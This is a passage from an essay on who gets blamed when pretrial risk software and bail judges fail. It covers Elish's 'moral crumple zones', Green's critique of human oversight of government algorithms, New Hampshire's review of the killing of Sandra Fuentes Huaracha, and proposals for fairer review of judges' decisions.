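Blaming an institution can leave nobody responsible. It is useful only if a named official has to fix the problem by a certain date and report the result. Blaming the institution also doesn't have to reduce the judge's share of the blame. If a judge ignores a threat that a court administrator gave her only five minutes to find, they can both be entirely at fault.

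### Does a human decision-maker protect the public or the system?

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people tend to blame the nearest human when a complex system fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Operators thought there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank. Managers had also kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and an attempt to clear that pipe set off the accident.

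Elish expects misplaced blame mainly soon after a highly publicised accident. She contrasts such accidents with the case of the Therac-25, a machine that gave cancer patients massive overdoses of radiation in the 1980s. Investigators had spent months studying the causes before the story became public, and the blame went to the manufacturer. Killings by released defendants are more like the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, because politicians often name a culprit within days.

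Elish's argument applies imperfectly to bail. She writes about people with limited control over an automated system, whereas a judge can reject the software's recommendation, and many often do. The public also sometimes blames the software, as the anger in San Francisco showed. Her argument fits better if the system is the whole pretrial process, including the agency that miscounts a jail sentence or the county that has no monitoring equipment.

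*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, court rulings and other policy documents that call for a person to oversee government software. Green argues that officials adopt software because it predicts better than people, then ask people to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. Research suggests that people often accept bad advice from software and reject good advice. The promise of oversight still reassures the public, so agencies can adopt flawed tools, and their leaders can blame the person overseeing the tool if something goes wrong.

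Green thinks the ruling in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin sentencing case, is contradictory, because risk scores can improve sentences only if they change some of them. The court approved of the scores as a way to improve sentences, but upheld Loomis's sentence because the score had made no difference to it.

He proposes that an agency should have to justify a tool before using it. The agency would publish evidence that the tool is accurate and that people make better decisions with it, starting with laboratory tests. The public would also have to approve. Decisions that need a lot of individual judgement would stay with people unless rigorous research showed that the software helped.

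Later evidence partly supports Green. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than the software, but the judge in Dane County made fewer mistakes than the tool would have. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores, as Green acknowledges. He also argues that if a tool leaves out something essential to the decision, the agency should fix the tool or stop using it. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude almost every bail tool, because no formula can list every threat a defendant might make. But his proposal would make the officials who choose the tool responsible while they can still change their minds.

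#### Why not remove the judge?

If most judges do worse than the software, a court could let the software decide. The main objection is that this would remove the only person who hears the defendant and can act on what he says. Green also rejects full automation for decisions like these, because software applies fixed rules and can't adapt to circumstances its designers didn't foresee.

The objection is weaker where hearings are brief or don't happen. Defendants would lose less in places like Utah, where judges make the first decision without a hearing. It is a better argument for giving judges time to listen than for keeping five-minute hearings. Even so, a judge can read a victim's statement, notice that a score doesn't fit the facts, and be asked to explain her decision.

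### How New Hampshire reviewed a killing

In April 2025 Sandra Marisol Fuentes Huaracha told police in Berlin, New Hampshire, that her husband, Michael Gleason Jr., had sexually assaulted her and stolen at least $8,000. Police arrested him on charges that included kidnapping, and he got out on $5,000 cash bail. On July 6 he hid in the restaurant where she worked, shot her dead and killed himself.

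The state attorney general reviewed how police and prosecutors had handled the case. The table summarises the conclusions in the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Attorney General’s Report Regarding the Murder of Sandra Marisol Fuentes Huaracha* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | What happened | The department's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| April 27 | The police prosecutor asked for detention, but a magistrate set bail | The request was appropriate |
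| April 28 | A judge also refused detention, and the prosecutor did not appeal | Not appealing was reasonable |
| May 21 | The prosecutor did not ask for detention again | A third request would almost certainly have failed |
| After May 21 | Police looked into alleged breaches of a protective order, but nobody asked to revoke bail | The slow pace needed further review |
| July 1 | A minor accused Gleason of sexual assault | Police lacked grounds to seek revocation, and no hearing could have taken place in time |
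| July 4 | A friend warned that Gleason had talked of killing himself and his wife, and an officer phoned Gleason | The response was "wholly insufficient" |

The department mostly judged people on what they knew at the time. It applied the law in force in April, which required "clear and convincing" evidence of danger, rather than the lower standard that took effect in September. It criticised the handling of the July 4 phone call because the officer already had the warning and did not tell Fuentes or call the friend back, a criticism that would have been fair even if she had survived.

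The department's reasoning was weaker elsewhere. To decide whether the prosecutor should have appealed, it informally surveyed experienced prosecutors, few if any of whom had considered such an appeal. His decision not to appeal was therefore usual, but the usual practice may have been too passive. The department also noted that a handgun police had missed in Gleason's home played no part in the killing, which is true but has no bearing on whether police searched carefully. Its better argument was that the gun was hidden behind a curtain.

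#### The bail decision itself

The attorney general did not assess whether the magistrate, Stephanie Johnson, or the judge, Janet Subers, should have detained Gleason. A committee of the state's courts had already considered that question in August. The Laconia Daily Sun (2025) reported that the committee looked for facts "known or available at the time" and concluded that there was enough evidence to detain him.

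This was the right question, but the committee could not fully answer it. According to a passage quoted in NH Journal's *DOJ*, the committee had no transcript or recording of Johnson's hearing, so it did not know what information and arguments she had heard. "Available" facts may include some that nobody mentioned to her. She did have a four-page handwritten account of the assault, according to the Concord Monitor, so the committee had good reason to think she had missed signs of danger. But evidence sufficient for detention doesn't prove that release was unreasonable. Subers reached the same conclusion as Johnson the next day, which may mean that both applied the legal standard too strictly, or that Subers was reluctant to contradict a colleague.

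The committee members also knew that Fuentes was dead. Aiyer and colleagues' results suggest that knowing this would have made the release look worse to them, however hard they tried to ignore it.

Politicians were less careful to separate the decision from its outcome. A state representative demanded Johnson's resignation within days of the killing, before anyone had reviewed the case. Governor Kelly Ayotte repeated the demand when the committee issued its report. The next day, the courts confirmed that Johnson no longer worked for them, the Concord Monitor reported. A new law was already about to abolish her position.

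The court review also left a misleading impression about Gleason's guns. Its members found no record that police had taken them, because officers had written "N/A" on the court forms. The attorney general's investigators found that police had seized 24 firearms on the day of the arrest. Gleason killed Fuentes with a shotgun he had borrowed the day before from a relative who didn't know about the arrest. Reviewers who rely on court paperwork can blame people for failures that did not happen.

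The published accounts mention no pretrial risk score for Gleason, and a tool like the PSA would probably not have helped. He was 50, and his lawyer argued that he had no criminal history. If that was right, he would have received the lowest possible scores for missing court and for a new arrest, and no violence flag. The best evidence of danger was his wife's account, which the PSA would not have counted, so a person had to read it and take it seriously.

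#### What the institutions could have done

Gleason's county did not offer electronic monitoring, although eight of the state's ten counties did. With a monitor, the court could have banned him from the restaurant and received an alert if he went there. He entered the restaurant at about 7:12 that morning, almost two and a half hours before Fuentes arrived. An alert could have saved her if the equipment had worked and someone had acted on it. In Constantin Beldie's case, however, a technician failed to report a violation.

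Berlin's police chief fired the officer who made the 74-second phone call. NHPR's *Berlin police internal review finds ‘glaring failure’ in response before homicide* (2026) reports that the department's own review also found other failures. Fuentes had said that Gleason was driving past her home and workplace, but police took no statement and opened no stalking investigation. The department now plans to have a supervisor review every domestic violence call. The officer was partly to blame, because he could easily have warned her. But having a second person check each call does more to protect future victims than firing him.

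The state's new Domestic Violence Fatality Review Committee also took up the case. In its first report, the committee called for better police training, stronger accountability for offenders and a more responsive court system, according to *N.H. panel calls for better statewide response to prevent domestic violence killings* (Gopalakrishnan, 2026).

### Better ways to review decisions

#### Record reasons for every decision

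A judge should briefly record why she released or detained someone, whether or not she followed the software, so that following it isn't the easier choice. The Berlin case shows why a record matters, but judges can use stock phrases, and there is little evidence that writing reasons improves decisions. Green lists written justifications for overrides among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate.

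Judges could record a provisional decision before they see the software's recommendation. Green cites experiments in which a similar step helped people use an algorithm's advice better. The record would also show whether the recommendation had changed the judge's mind, which June Rodgers could not establish when she sued over her son's death.

#### Hide the outcome from reviewers

A review panel could read the defendant's file without knowing what the defendant did next, along with files from similar cases that ended well. If most of the panel would have released the defendant, the court should look for a problem in its rules or its information before disciplining the judge. The evidence for blind review comes from experiments with hypothetical medical cases, not from bail courts. Blind review would also be difficult after a widely reported killing, when every local judge knows the defendant's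 name, so the panel might have to come from another state.

Lyn Schollett, who leads a New Hampshire coalition against domestic and sexual violence, wants courts to review domestic violence cases routinely. Routine reviews would help because a court that examines only the releases that ended in a killing can't tell whether the warning signs it finds were unusual or also appeared in hundreds of cases that ended without violence.

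#### Track both kinds of error

Courts should measure needless detention as well as misconduct after release. They can estimate needless detention for a whole court or a large group of judges by comparing strict and lenient judges, as Angelova and colleagues did. Estimates for individual judges are too noisy to be the only basis for discipline.

Many places would first have to collect the data. Since 1986, New Hampshire law has provided for a centre to analyse criminal justice statistics, but as far as the attorney general's office knows, the centre has never been fully operational.

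#### Give judges feedback

Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback and teaching them which facts matter, such as how much money bail a defendant can afford. They cite research on forecasting tournaments, where training helped mainly by making people's forecasts less erratic. That research makes feedback promising, but it did not test feedback in a bail court.

Feedback to judges would have to cover common events, such as missed court dates, because a single judge sees too few arrests for serious violence to learn from them. The judge in the earlier example, who releases 200 people a year, would see about two. At the mid-Atlantic city's rate of misconduct, about 32 of those 200 people would miss court or be arrested again, enough for her to look for patterns.

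#### Limit overrides by judges who predict poorly

Angelova and colleagues argue that no single rule on overrides suits every judge. A strict rule would waste the skill of the best judges, who improve on the software, but other judges might do better by following it. The researchers suggest constraining the least skilled judges if training fails.

There is fairly strong evidence that judges differ in skill, but the weak ones are hard to identify. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which managers who often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse employees, but they found no clear link between frequent overrides and worse outcomes among bail judges. A cap on overrides could therefore restrain some of the best judges.

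A court could instead ask a second judge to approve overrides by any judge whose results had been clearly poor for several years. This should apply to harsh overrides as well as lenient ones, or it would only add to the pressure to detain. Elected judges might object that the court was taking away a power voters had given them. The court would first have to check its cut-offs, because overrides can make up for cut-offs that are too harsh, as they may have done in Dane County.
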